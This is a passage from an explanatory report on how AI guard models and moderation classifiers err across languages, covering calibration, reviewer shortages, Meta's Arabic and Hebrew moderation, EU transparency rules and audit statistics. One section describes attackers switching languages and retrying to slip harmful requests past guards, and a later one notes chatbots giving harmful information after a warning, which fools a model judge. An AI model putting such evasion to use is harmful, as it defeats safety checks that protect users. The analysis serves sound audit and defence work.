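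If a language's scores are only shifted, setting a separate threshold has the same effect as correcting the scores. In language X from the guard-model example, where the difference in logits was always 2 too low, a threshold of 0.12 flags the same messages as a threshold of 0.5 would after correction. Correcting the scores is more convenient when a system has several thresholds or lets customers choose their own, because otherwise each threshold would need a separate version for X.

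### When there are too few reviewers

Sending a message to human review helps only if a reviewer who reads the language gets to it in time. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) reports that Facebook had about 15,000 reviewers for 60 billion posts a month in 2023, or one reviewer for every four million monthly posts.

Suppose group B is a language community that sends 1,000 messages a day, all of which need review. The platform's reviewers for that language can read 600 a day, and reviewers who read only English can't help. The queue grows by 400 a day, so after ten days it holds 4,000 messages, and a new message waits almost a week for review. During that wait, the platform must either leave abusive messages up or hide harmless ones.

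A fixed threshold sends posts to human review regardless of how long the queue is. Lykouris and Weng propose sending a post to review only when the expected harm of an automatic decision outweighs the delay that reviewing it would add for other posts. In their simulations, this worked substantially better than rules that did not account for congestion. But in a language with few reviewers, the system would decide more posts by itself, including many that it is likely to get wrong.

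The effects can also last, because reviewers' decisions become training data. If the system sends reviewers few messages in a language, or they never get to those messages, the classifier gets few new labels in the language where labels are most needed.

An operator can also shorten the queue by blocking more. After the attacks of October 7, 2023, Meta lowered its thresholds for automatically removing content from Israel and Gaza, in all languages. According to the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, the change covered hate speech and bullying as well as violent content. Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war* reported that the threshold for offensive content fell from 80% to 40%. If the scores were calibrated, Meta would have gone from treating a wrongful removal as four times as bad as a miss to treating it as two thirds as bad. In the two-group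 example, blocking every score of 0.4 or above would remove all of B's corrected messages, 578 of them harmless, and no more of A's than before.

The Oversight Board's *Al-Shifa Hospital* describes one wrongful removal from this period. Meta's software took down a video showing dead and injured people after a strike on or near a hospital in Gaza, then automatically rejected the user's appeal because its classifiers had assigned a high confidence score. Meta restored the video after the Board selected the case. The lower thresholds had reduced the risk of missing harmful content where human review was limited, but made mistaken removals more likely. The case does not show whether the lower thresholds caused this removal, and the high confidence score suggests that the video might have been removed without them.

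Companies are also giving more reviews to AI. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that Meta would soon rely less on outside moderators, although RTÉ quotes the company as saying that people will still review content. Citing the Financial Times, heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* reported that language models had already replaced half of human review requests. A model can clear a queue quickly in any language, but its review adds little if it has the same trouble with Somali as the classifier that deferred the message.

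### Whose errors should set the target

An operator with limited money for labels and reviewers has to decide which languages to improve first. Ordinary users write in the languages they speak, regardless of how well the monitor handles them. Traffic-weighted error, which weights each language by its share of messages, is a reasonable summary of the average ordinary user's experience, though a Hindi speaker still faces the Hindi error rate.

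Someone who wants to misuse a chatbot can choose the language, and translation software makes this easy. A classifier therefore protects against that person no better than it does in its worst language. HaloGuard 2.0 missed 4.6% of harmful responses in English and 22.2% in Hindi. If 99% of the harmful traffic were in English and 1% in Hindi, the overall miss rate would be 4.8%. Halving the Hindi rate would lower the overall rate by only 0.1 percentage points, but it would halve the success rate of attackers who use Hindi.

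A persistent attacker can do better still by trying several languages. HaloGuard 2.0's miss rate in Arabic was 7.4%. If its mistakes in English, Arabic and Hindi were independent, at least one of three attempts would get through 31% of the time. Mistakes on the same request are probably related, so the true figure may be lower, but it can't be below the miss rate for Hindi.

The worst language matters less on a comment site, because abusers usually want their targets to understand them. It is also a poor guide to false positives, since few people with harmless messages would switch to a language in which they are more likely to be blocked. A chatbot company could therefore set a limit on misses that applies in every language and judge over-blocking by how many users it affects. It could check separately that harmless messages in any one language are not blocked much more often than in the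 rest.

Attackers who move to a poorly protected language also make its scores less accurate. Elkan shows how a probability *p* should change when the base rate goes from *b* to *b*′ and harmful and harmless messages otherwise look the same as before:

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{b'/(1-b')}{b/(1-b)}$$

If the base rate of harmful messages in a language rises from 2% to 10%, a message with a score of 0.3, calibrated at the old rate, now has a 70% chance of being harmful. Under the cost rule, that message moves from just above the threshold for review to just below the threshold for blocking, but its score stays at 0.3 until someone labels new messages in that language and uses them to recalibrate the classifier.

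## What deployed platforms have disclosed about errors by language

Researchers can run a guard model on any messages they like, but they rarely see the posts a platform's own classifiers score, or the resulting scores. They depend on company disclosures, leaked documents and outside tests to learn whether classifiers also perform differently across languages in real use. This evidence mostly fits the benchmark results, but very little of it gives an error rate for a particular language.

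### Arabic and Hebrew in May 2021

In May 2021, protests over the eviction of Palestinian families in East Jerusalem grew into a war between Israel and Hamas. Civil society groups complained to Meta about restrictions on Palestinian posts and a rise in antisemitic ones. The Oversight Board recommended an independent check of whether Meta moderated Arabic and Hebrew without bias, and Meta hired BSR, a sustainable business consultancy, to carry it out. BSR interviewed staff and users, examined individual cases and analysed internal data. It published its findings in September 2022.

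In both Arabic and Hebrew, Meta wrongly removed posts or penalised accounts (over-enforcement) and left up posts that broke its rules (under-enforcement). Arabic had more over-enforcement per user, and Hebrew had more under-enforcement. Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but no working one in Hebrew, and it had lost Hebrew-speaking staff and contractors in the weeks before the crisis. A missing classifier causes no over-blocking but gives no protection, like the word list that flagged nothing in romanised Hindi.

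Some of the difference came from Meta's rules. The company restricts praise of organisations that the United States designates as terrorist, and one of them, Hamas, governed Gaza. The rules made no exception for praising what Hamas did as a government, so even a perfect classifier would have removed more Palestinian posts than Israeli ones. Violations of this rule carried particularly steep penalties.

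BSR named two possible causes of the wrong removals in Arabic and asked Meta to investigate them. First, the classifiers may have made more errors in Palestinian Arabic, which is less common than other dialects. The classifiers had learned from the decisions of human reviewers, who may have misread the dialect. Researchers found the same problem with labels for African American English. Second, Meta may have sent posts to reviewers who didn't understand the dialect. According to the International Crisis Group, most of Facebook's Arabic-speaking reviewers knew Moroccan Arabic and couldn't always identify hate speech or threats from other regions.

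In the best-known mistake of the crisis, Instagram hid the hashtag #AlAqsa, which people were using for the Al-Aqsa Mosque in Jerusalem. Arab News' *Facebook's language gaps weaken screening of hate, terrorism* (2021) reported that Facebook blamed its algorithms at the time. BSR found that a contractor had added the hashtag to a block list while copying terms from a US Treasury list that included the Al Aqsa Brigade. The block list caused the error, not a classifier, so a count of wrongly hidden posts can include many that no classifier scored.

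BSR published no error rates, because Meta's data wasn't reliable enough for detailed disclosure. BSR adjusted for the number of Arabic and Hebrew speakers, but had no data on how often posts in each language broke the rules. If Arabic speakers posted more about the war, or if a larger share of their posts broke the rules, they could have had more wrong removals per person even if the classifier was equally accurate in both languages. The finding about under-enforcement in Hebrew is even less certain, because Meta didn't measure under-enforcement and BSR had to rely on documents and interviews.

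On peak days, cases also rose to as much as ten times their usual number. If much of this was a real increase in harmful posts, Elkan's formula for a changed base rate implies that scores calibrated before the crisis would have been too low during it.

Meta (2025) reported in a final update on BSR's advice that it had implemented 16 of the 21 recommendations. Since November 2024, a system has detected the dialect of Arabic posts and prioritized sending them to moderators likely to understand it. Meta expects this to reduce errors, but the update contains no measurements. The company also decided not to track how much hate speech targets particular groups, such as Jews or Muslims, because it had other priorities. Without this data, it will be hard for Meta to tell whether it misses more abuse of one group than of another.

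### Leaked figures and the trouble with appeals

Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, leaked internal documents that contain some of the few error figures for a single language. Arab News reported that Facebook had found it was wrong in nearly half of the Arabic takedowns that users appealed. MPR News' *Facebook's language gaps weaken screening of hate, terrorism* (2021) quotes one of the documents: "We were incorrectly enforcing counterterrorism content in Arabic." York and McSherry (2026), in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, still cite the leaked evidence on terrorism detection to argue that accountability must keep pace with automation.

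"Nearly half" sounds like the share of all Arabic removals that were wrong, but people whose posts broke no rules are probably more likely to appeal. Suppose a share *w* of removals is wrong, and that users appeal a fraction *a*<sub>wrong</sub> of the wrong removals and *a*<sub>right</sub> of the right ones. If reviewers decide every appeal correctly, the share of appeals that succeed is

$$\frac{w\,a_{\text{wrong}}}{w\,a_{\text{wrong}} + (1-w)\,a_{\text{right}}}$$

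If half of appeals succeed, and people whose posts were wrongly removed appeal as often as people whose posts were rightly removed, then half of all removals were wrong. If the wrongly removed group is ten times as likely to appeal, only about 9% of removals were wrong, which would still be a serious problem.

Comparing languages is harder because their users can also differ in how often they appeal. The table shows three hypothetical languages in which users appeal 5% of correct removals.

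| | Language P | Language Q | Language R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts removed | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrongly removed | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Share of wrong removals appealed | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| Successful appeals | 50 | 10 | 20 |
| Unsuccessful appeals | 45 | 45 | 40 |
| Share of appeals that succeed | 53% | 18% | 33% |
| Share of removals reversed | 5% | 1% | 2% |

P and Q have the same error rate, but appeals succeed three times as often in P. R has twice as many wrong removals as P but looks better on both of the usual measures.

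Differences like these are plausible. Many of the people BSR interviewed saw Meta as one more powerful entity silencing Palestinians, and felt helpless to change it. People who feel that way may not bother to appeal. A wrong removal can then leave a strike on their account that makes later posts less visible, because Meta cancels the strike only if the user appeals and wins. Reviewers also make mistakes, and if they misread a dialect, they will reject valid appeals in it, so the language will appear to have fewer errors than it does.

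The European Commission counted almost 50 million reversed decisions in the first two years of the EU's Digital Services Act (*Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions*, 2026). That is many mistakes, but the total doesn't show which languages had the highest error rates.

Appeals are even less useful for checking calibration. They mostly concern messages that scored above the threshold, so they can't be used to estimate what share of the messages below it are harmful. If a classifier gave every Hebrew message a score of 0.1, it would remove none of them, and nobody would appeal a removal. Readers can report harmful messages that stay up, but the figures leave out any that nobody reports.

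### Evidence of missed harm

Kissane's *Meta in Myanmar, Part III* also quotes an estimate from leaked documents that Facebook took action on only 0.23% of hate speech in Afghanistan. The highest figure for hate speech anywhere in the disclosures was 5%, which still means that Facebook missed 95%. Afghanistan's lower rate therefore matters less than it would if other places had been well protected.

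Platforms often publish a more flattering number, the proactive removal rate, which is the share of removed videos that the platform found before anyone reported them. TikTok's was 99.1% worldwide in the last quarter of 2025, according to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*. A platform that removed only 5% of harmful videos, but found all of those itself, would have a proactive removal rate of 100% and a miss rate of 95%.

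A list of removals doesn't show what a platform missed, but outsiders can count some misses by submitting harmful material themselves. APC's *Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* describes a 2024 test with 22 advertisements in Hindi, Gujarati, Kannada, Bengali and English that contained slurs against Muslims and calls for their elimination. Meta approved 14, and another three after small changes that kept the message. The sample is too small to compare the five languages, and the test covered only advertisements, not ordinary posts.

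### What European law requires

The Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish reports on their moderation, including indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated tools. Under Article 42, the largest platforms, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, have to break these indicators down by official language of the member states and report the number of moderators for each language. This should make it possible to compare moderation in, say, Danish and Polish on the same platform.

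The breakdown covers 24 languages and doesn't separate dialects. It leaves out Arabic, Turkish and Russian, which many people in the EU write in, as well as Hindi, Swahili and Igbo. Even a complete report would therefore have no data on most of the languages in which guard models did worst.

Article 15 introduces the accuracy indicators but sets no formula for them, so a platform can check a sample of automated removals and report the share that were correct. This share is the positive predictive value, and it can be high even when the classifier misses nearly all violating content. According to Global Dating Insights, TikTok's systems handled 93.8% of violating content without human review in the second half of 2025, and later checks confirmed 97.6% of those decisions. The second figure seems to be a positive predictive value.

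An accuracy of 97.6% still allows many errors. TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them automatically (Drecksler, 2026, *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU*). If 2.4% of the automated removals were wrong, about 2.3 million uploads would have been removed in error. These errors might not be spread evenly across languages. A language with 1% of the automated removals could have an error rate of 30% and add only 0.3 percentage points to the overall error rate.

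The kind of content matters as much as the language. The table shows some of the removals in Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), which covers the EU from January to June 2025. The percentages are calculated from Meta's counts.

| Reason for removal | Posts removed | Removed automatically |
|---|---|---|
| Spam | 10,943,611 | 99% |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 2,884,181 | 94% |
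| Bullying and harassment | 1,355,744 | 15% |
| Hateful conduct | 923,388 | 49% |
| Violence and incitement | 682,851 | 11% |
| All removals, including other reasons | 23,800,120 | 81% |

Spam makes up 56% of the automated removals and hateful conduct about 2%, so an accuracy rate for all automated removals would mostly reflect the accuracy of the spam filter. Even if a quarter of the automated removals for hateful conduct were wrong, those errors would add only 0.6 percentage points to the overall error rate. A reader would need figures broken down by both language and type of violation to learn whether a hate speech classifier works as well in Polish as in French.

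Changes in what platforms count also make it hard to track accuracy over time. TikTok (2025) reported removing about 27.8 million pieces of content in the EU in the first half of 2025, and the figure a year later was about four times as high. TikTok began counting comments in between, which may account for much of the increase. A classifier for short comments may also have a different error rate from one for videos.

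Transparency reports under the EU's Digital Services Act are becoming easier to compare. Snap's *Den Europæiske Union DSA-gennemsigtighedsrapport* (2026) follows a standard format, with separate data files for automated tools, appeals and staff. But KPMG (2026) reviewed the audits that the Act requires and found that, although results were steadily improving, transparency reporting remained a challenge.

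Outside the EU, companies usually publish worldwide averages. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the company wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the content posted on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter of 2025. Nearly all posts are harmless, so this is close to a false positive rate. But it doesn't measure what share of removals were wrong. TikTok removed about 0.5% of uploaded videos in the last quarter of 2025. If Meta removed the same share of posts, almost a fifth of its removals could have been wrong and the figure would still be below 0.1%.

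Meta estimates what it misses using prevalence, the share of views that go to content that breaks its rules. This is better than any measure based on appeals, but it depends on people labelling a sample correctly. On Instagram, the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025. Meta attributed the increase to changes in reviewers' training and procedures that affected how they labelled the sample. If such changes can raise the figure by about half, so could differences between the reviewers for two languages. Meta is also starting to use AI for this measurement. A model that misclassifies Somali posts could then miss abuse on the platform and leave the same abuse out of the estimate.

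### Meta's move to language models

In March 2026, Meta announced that it would use more advanced AI systems to enforce its rules over the next few years. Meta (2026) reported that the new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before. The company says they can also adapt to regional slang and code words. This could help speakers of languages that had no classifier, as was the case for Hebrew in 2021. But the announcement gives no error rates by language, so it doesn't show how accurate the systems are in each one.

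The 98% figure is also easy to misread. In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, the Oversight Board's response to the plan, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues describe the systems as working in 98% of the languages that people online speak. That would be a much stronger claim than working in the languages of 98% of people online. A few widely spoken languages account for most internet users, so a system could reach 98% of people and still leave out many small languages.

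Meta planned to have language models take over more than 90% of human reviews for some types of content by the end of 2026, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. In November, employees told the Guardian that the systems often failed to understand nuance, particularly outside English, and wrongly took down posts. Users also found it harder to get mistakes fixed. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes Meta's reply that in its latest tests the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and found 10% more violations.

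The employees and Meta could both be right. Suppose human reviewers make 1,000 mistakes, 900 in widely used languages and 100 in the rest. If the new systems make 720 in the first group and 150 in the second, they make 13% fewer mistakes in total but 50% more in the less widely used languages. Meta's figures suggest that the reduction varies widely by type of content. In March, the company reported that mistakes had fallen by more than 60% for adult sexual solicitation. It hasn't said how the 13% varies by language, and the employees gave impressions rather than counts, so what the two sides have made public can't settle the dispute.

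Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors online censorship, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, according to *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026). The monthly rate is about six times as high, but more people may have heard of the group and reported to it. Some of the takedowns may have been correct, and the counts aren't broken down by language.

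Meta trained the models partly on decisions that human reviewers had made on appeals, heise online reported. Languages whose speakers rarely appeal would supply few of these examples, which is a more specific reason to check smaller languages. Training on appeals may still improve average accuracy, since the decisions include cases where the first judgment was wrong.

Aswad and colleagues asked Meta to publish its test results and show how the models perform across cultures and conflict zones. In October, the Oversight Board opened a public consultation on guidance for the whole industry with *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026). The Board asked for research on low-resource languages and for ways to test and audit the systems. It has early, confidential access to Meta's new system, so it may be able to check claims that outsiders can't.

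In one response, CyberWell (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns against online antisemitism, described an Instagram video celebrating the Holocaust in which a juice box emoji stood for Jews. The code relies on "juice" sounding like "Jews" in English, so translating the post for a test in another language would lose the pun.

### AI companies

The public figures from AI companies leave similar gaps. OpenAI's figures for 40 languages, for example, cover only ranking quality, not error rates.

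Tests of whole chatbots don't fill this gap. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026), the Oversight Board asked models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI to write flyers and poems critical of governments, and compared refusal rates by jurisdiction. The models were significantly less likely to criticise restrictive regimes. A refusal might come from the chatbot's own training or from a guard model that checks the prompt, and both look much the same to the user. Only the company can tell them apart, because it has the guard's score for each prompt. It could also group the prompts by language and have native speakers label a sample at each score, including the low scores that never lead to an appeal.

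## How to test small groups without being misled by noise

Suppose a company has native speakers label a sample of messages at each score in every language. Languages with fewer users will usually get fewer labels, and several common measures of unequal treatment rise as samples shrink, even when the classifier treats all groups alike. As a result, an auditor may report a problem that doesn't exist or dismiss a real one as noise.

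### Why ECE runs high in small samples

Take 25 messages that a perfectly calibrated classifier scores at 0.2. On average five of them are harmful, but a particular sample might contain three or eight, for a harm rate of 12% or 32%. ECE counts the distance between the score and the harm rate, whatever its direction, so samples with too few harmful messages don't cancel out samples with too many. For *n* messages with a harm rate of *p*, the average distance is about

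$$0.8\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For these 25 messages, that comes to 0.064, so the bin's error would be about six points by chance. With 2,500 messages, it would be 0.6 points.

*Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries* (2026) calls this effect "folding" and notes that when two groups have similar true calibration, it is usually larger in the smaller group. Dividing a group into bins makes each sample even smaller. Surana's smallest identity group had 83 comments. If these fell evenly into ten bins, a perfectly calibrated classifier would have an average ECE of about 0.11. Real scores tend to cluster near zero and one, where chance errors are smaller, so the figure for that group was probably lower.

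In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) simulated a perfectly calibrated image classifier a million times, with 200 examples each time, and found that its expected calibration error (ECE) was systematically large. The bias in ECE was worst for perfectly calibrated models. It shrank when they put the same number of examples in each bin, rather than making bins equally wide, and when they subtracted the error expected from noise.

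Bins of equal size can give misleading calibration errors when many messages have the same score, as with guards that score nearly everything zero or one. *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* (2026) describes an audit that at first found significant differences in how well deepfake detectors were calibrated for different groups of people. After the researchers corrected how their software handled tied scores, each group's measured error fell by a factor of two to four, and none of the differences remained significant. The test data covered only 70 people, too few to detect gaps of the remaining size, so the detectors may still be better calibrated for some groups than for others.

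According to *meval* (2025), a paper on software for comparing groups, ECE is unsuitable for such comparisons because it changes with sample size. F1 and AUPRC are also flawed because they depend on the base rate. A guard that misses 5% of harmful messages and flags 5% of harmless ones has an F1 of 95% when half the test messages are harmful, but only 79% when a tenth are.

### The size of an error and the evidence for it

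Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues (2022), in *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions*, recommend a measure that needs no bins, the estimated cumulative calibration error, or ECCE. Sort a group's messages from the lowest score to the highest. Then go through them in order, keeping a running total of label minus score, where the label is 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. The total climbs where scores are too low and falls where they are too high. ECCE is the largest net climb or fall over any stretch of scores, divided by the number of messages:

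$$\text{ECCE} = \frac{1}{n}\,\max_{i\le j}\,\Bigl|\sum_{k=i}^{j}(y_k - s_k)\Bigr|$$

In group B of the two-group example, the 900 messages scored at 0.2 should include 180 harmful ones but include 360, so the total rises by 180. It then falls by 18 over the 100 messages scored at 0.8. ECCE is therefore 180/1,000, or 0.18.

ECCE also runs high in small samples, but by a predictable amount. The unit for this is

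$$\sigma = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{n} s_k(1-s_k)}$$

and in a large, perfectly calibrated sample, ECCE averages about 1.6σ. In group B, σ is 0.013 and ECCE is 14σ, far more than chance would produce. If the auditor had labelled only 20 messages from B and found the same rates, ECCE would still be 0.18, but that would be only 2σ, which could easily be noise.

| Measure | Group A | Group B | Question it answers |
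|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.02 | 0.20 | How far are the scores from the harm rates, on average? |
| ECCE | 0.02 | 0.18 | How large is the miscalibration, at its worst over any range of scores? |
| ECCE divided by σ | 4.7 | 14.2 | How strong is the evidence of miscalibration? |
| Multicalibration error | – | 14.2 | How strong is the evidence in the group where it is strongest? |

Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues prove that, as data accumulates, ECCE reaches zero for a perfectly calibrated classifier, but ECE does not if the analyst keeps narrowing the bins so that each holds only a limited number of messages. They also warn that analysts can change ECE, deliberately or not, by choosing different bins, which is a problem if a regulator sets a limit on ECE.

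ECCE weights errors by the number of messages, which is a drawback for moderation. B's 18-point error at a score of 0.8 changes the total by only 0.018. The system flags messages with that score, so an operator should check their calibration separately.

The last row of the table comes from *Measuring multi-calibration* (Guy, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025). They calculate ECCE for every group, divide it by that group's σ, and take the largest result. They then multiply by σ for the whole population to return to a scale from 0 to 1. The table follows Tax and colleagues in leaving out this last step.

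Dividing by σ matters a great deal, and Guy and colleagues call the undivided version "completely useless". They predicted which of 134,094 Californian households owned a tablet computer, then measured calibration in up to 1,000 automatically generated groups, some with as few as ten members. With the division, recalibrating the model cut their measure from 0.057 to 0.017. Without it, the largest ECCE rose from 0.41 to 0.53, because it came from tiny groups where chance alone would produce about 0.2.

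But the scaled measure can give too much weight to large groups. If group A had ten times as many messages, its error of two points would be 15σ and would rank above B's error of 18 points. An operator should look at each group's ECCE as well as the maximum scaled value. The maximum over 1,000 groups will exceed 1.6σ by chance, so the operator needs to simulate the maximum that a calibrated classifier would produce.

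An auditor who doesn't know in advance which groups to check can search the data for badly calibrated ones, but measuring their error on the same data exaggerates it. *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (2026) uses one sample to find such groups and another to test them. On synthetic health data, a model had no detectable overall error, but this method showed that it underestimated illness in a group covering a third of the patient-years and overestimated it elsewhere. The method also gives a confidence interval for each group, which helps distinguish a small error (an interval of −1 to 1 point, for example) from too little data to tell (−15 to 15 points).

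### The gap between the best and worst languages

Reports often compare the language with the lowest error rate and the one with the highest. Even if a guard is equally accurate in every language, some language will come last by chance. Sabadin and colleagues simulated the gap for a system with a true error rate of 10% in every language:

| Languages compared | 100 cases in each | 400 cases in each | 800 cases in each |
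|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.4 points | 1.7 points | 1.2 points |
| 5 | 6.9 points | 3.5 points | 2.5 points |
| 10 | 9.2 points | 4.6 points | 3.3 points |
| 20 | 11.1 points | 5.6 points | 4.0 points |

With ten languages and 100 cases each, measured error rates would typically range from about 6% to 15%, even though the guard's true error rate is the same in every language. Quadrupling the number of cases only halves that gap.

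Analysts often estimate uncertainty with a bootstrap, redrawing cases at random from the sample many times and recalculating the result. This fails for the gap between the highest and lowest rates because that gap can never be negative, and redrawing adds noise to rates that chance has already spread apart. In the simulations, the bootstrap's 95% intervals never included the true gap when it was zero, and included it only 64% to 76% of the time when it was ten points.

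Sabadin and colleagues recommend a permutation test. It pools the results from all the languages and shuffles them among the languages, keeping the number of cases in each the same. Any differences between languages are then due to chance. After thousands of shuffles, the average gap between the highest and lowest rates is the gap to expect from noise, and the share of shuffles with a gap at least as large as the real one is the p-value. In their five-system comparison, the larger Qwen3Guard's false positive rates spanned 11.2 points, slightly less than the 11.6 expected by chance. Its miss rates spanned 68.6 points, compared with 23.5 expected.

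About 200 cases per language give an 80% chance of detecting one language with an error rate of 20% when the others have 10%. Detecting a rate of 15% takes about 800 per language. These numbers are nearly the same for five languages as for twenty, but each comparison needs its own set of cases. A test of misses and false positives in ten languages and five categories of harm would need 20,000 cases to detect ten-point differences. The test results should also include the worst language's error rate with an interval. If a guard makes 10 mistakes in 100 cases, the 95% interval runs from about 6% to 17%.

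These sample sizes assume independent cases. Test writers often produce many cases from one template by changing a single word, such as the name of the group under attack. A guard that misclassifies one version will probably misclassify the others. The five-system comparison used few templates for its hateful cases, so the gap expected by chance was 1.7 times as large as with independent cases. Because noise shrinks with the square root of the sample size, the 140 or so cases in each language were equivalent to only about 50 independent ones. When cases share templates, the permutation test should shuffle whole templates rather than individual cases. Similarly, when one person wrote many of the messages, it should keep that person's messages together.

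### Finding rare harm

Real traffic contains few harmful messages. If 0.1% of messages are harmful, a random sample needs 200,000 messages to contain the 200 harmful ones needed to detect a ten-point difference in miss rates. Testing ten languages this way would require two million labels.

The classifier's own scores can reduce this number. Suppose a language has a million messages, 1,000 of them harmful, and the system flags those that score 0.5 or more. The operator can afford 10,000 labels, and samples high scores far more heavily than low ones:

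| Score | Messages | Harmful | Labelled | Harmful found, on average | Weight of each label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | 1,000 | 600 | 300 | 180 | 3.3 |
| 0.01 to 0.5 | 9,000 | 300 | 2,700 | 90 | 3.3 |
| Below 0.01 | 990,000 | 100 | 7,000 | 0.7 | 141 |

A random sample of 10,000 messages would contain about ten harmful ones, but this sample contains about 271. To undo the uneven sampling, the operator weights each label by the number of messages it represents. On average, this gives 600 harmful messages caught and 400 missed, which matches the true miss rate of 40%. The estimate is about as precise as one from labeling 44,000 randomly chosen messages.

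The lowest band still makes the estimate unstable. If the 7,000 labelled messages there include no harmful ones, the estimated miss rate is 33%. One harmful message raises it to 42%, and two raise it to 49%. Leaving out the band would avoid these jumps but would always exclude the 100 harmful messages in it. A classifier that handles a language poorly will probably have more of its misses there.

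*Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2023) proposes this kind of sampling so that platforms can report recall at a reasonable cost. The weights keep the estimate right on average even if the classifier is poor, though a poor classifier saves fewer labels. Wei and colleagues also point out that a platform that knows what share of its posts are harmful can calculate recall by dividing its correct removals by the estimated number of harmful posts.

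Pinterest uses a similar method every day to estimate what share of views go to content that breaks its rules (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*). An item's chance of selection rises with its views and its risk score. A small constant ensures that even the lowest-scoring items can be selected, and new items without a score get the day's median. The team can break down one sample by viewer country and other categories. Very uneven weights reduce precision, so the team tracks the effective sample size, which is the number of equally weighted items that would give the same precision. A global sample may contain too few items in a small language, in which case the operator would have to set a minimum for that language.

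### Labels taken only from flagged messages

Many companies already have plenty of labels from moderators who review what the classifier flags. With only these labels, the operator in the table could tell that 60% of flags are correct, but not that the system missed 400 harmful messages. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) compares it to verification bias, an older problem in medicine in which doctors confirm a diagnosis only in patients they chose to test.

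Labelling more flagged messages doesn't help if unflagged ones are never labelled. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) notes that a model trained on such data can only extrapolate to the kinds of cases that never receive a label, and that nobody can check its accuracy on them. An operator can avoid this by having people label a random sample of unflagged messages from each score band in every language.

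### Translated and native-written tests

Companies also use benchmarks, which avoid the shortage of harmful messages by deliberately including many. *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026) reviewed 37 benchmarks, 27 of them about safety. Native speakers wrote all the material in eight, two consisted entirely of translations from English, two were synthetic, and 25 mixed these methods. These categories are somewhat uncertain because two raters agreed only weakly on how much of a benchmark's data was native (0.21 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement).

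Translated tests should make languages easier to compare, but translation can introduce many errors. LinguaSafe, one of the benchmarks in the review, reports errors in 71% of its Bengali translations and 36% of its Malay ones. Revision by language models and people reduced these rates to 12% and 3%. When ChatGPT was used to translate unsafe material for another benchmark, it sometimes refused or changed the meaning.

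Native writers can include local subjects and everyday speech. IndoSafety found that models which seemed safe in formal Indonesian gave unsafe answers much more often in colloquial Indonesian and Javanese. But 18 of the 27 safety benchmarks did not account for dialects or mixed languages, and only five systematically measured false positives. One of the five was used to test filters that block text to which a language model assigns a low probability. The filters blocked 87% of harmless Bengali queries and 98% of harmless queries in mixed languages.

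Native-written tests are expensive, and many are small. AfriHate, which covers 15 African languages, took more than 20 institutions to build, yet some of its languages have fewer than 200 examples of hate speech, too few to detect a ten-point difference in miss rates.

Native-written cases also make languages harder to compare, because one language's test may be easier than another's. In a hate speech competition covering four languages, the best system did better in Bodo, a low-resource language of India, than in English (F1 of 85% against 81%). The Bodo examples were easier, and annotators had agreed more about them. Measuring native speakers' accuracy on the same cases, as Sabadin and colleagues did, helps show whether a low score reflects a hard test or a weak guard. Native-written cases are still the better guide to how a guard will work in one language, but carefully checked translations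 are useful for comparing languages on the same requests.

Some differences are too large for these problems to explain fully. On RabakBench, a benchmark for Singapore, WildGuard's F1 was 79% in Singlish (a local English-based creole) and 2% in Tamil.

### Human and model judges

People who read every language in a test are hard to find, so researchers increasingly use a language model to judge the results. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's judgments with people's. Government AI institutes and offices from several countries and the European Union tested two open chatbots in ten languages. A third model judged whether each answer was acceptable, and people then judged the same answers.

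| Language | Model judge disagreed with people |
|---|---|
| Japanese | 18.9% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Mandarin | 10.6% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Korean | 6.7% |
| Cantonese, English, Kiswahili and Malay | 5% or less |

Most often, the chatbot had begun with a warning and then given harmful information anyway, and the judge accepted the answer because of the warning. This mistake makes chatbots look safer than they are, and it can reverse a comparison between languages. Suppose a chatbot gives harmful answers to 20% of requests in both English and Japanese, and the judge misses a quarter of them in English and three quarters in Japanese. The judge would report 15% in English and 5% in Japanese. The institutes avoided this by using the human labels for their main results, which put every language within about 10 to 15 points of English.

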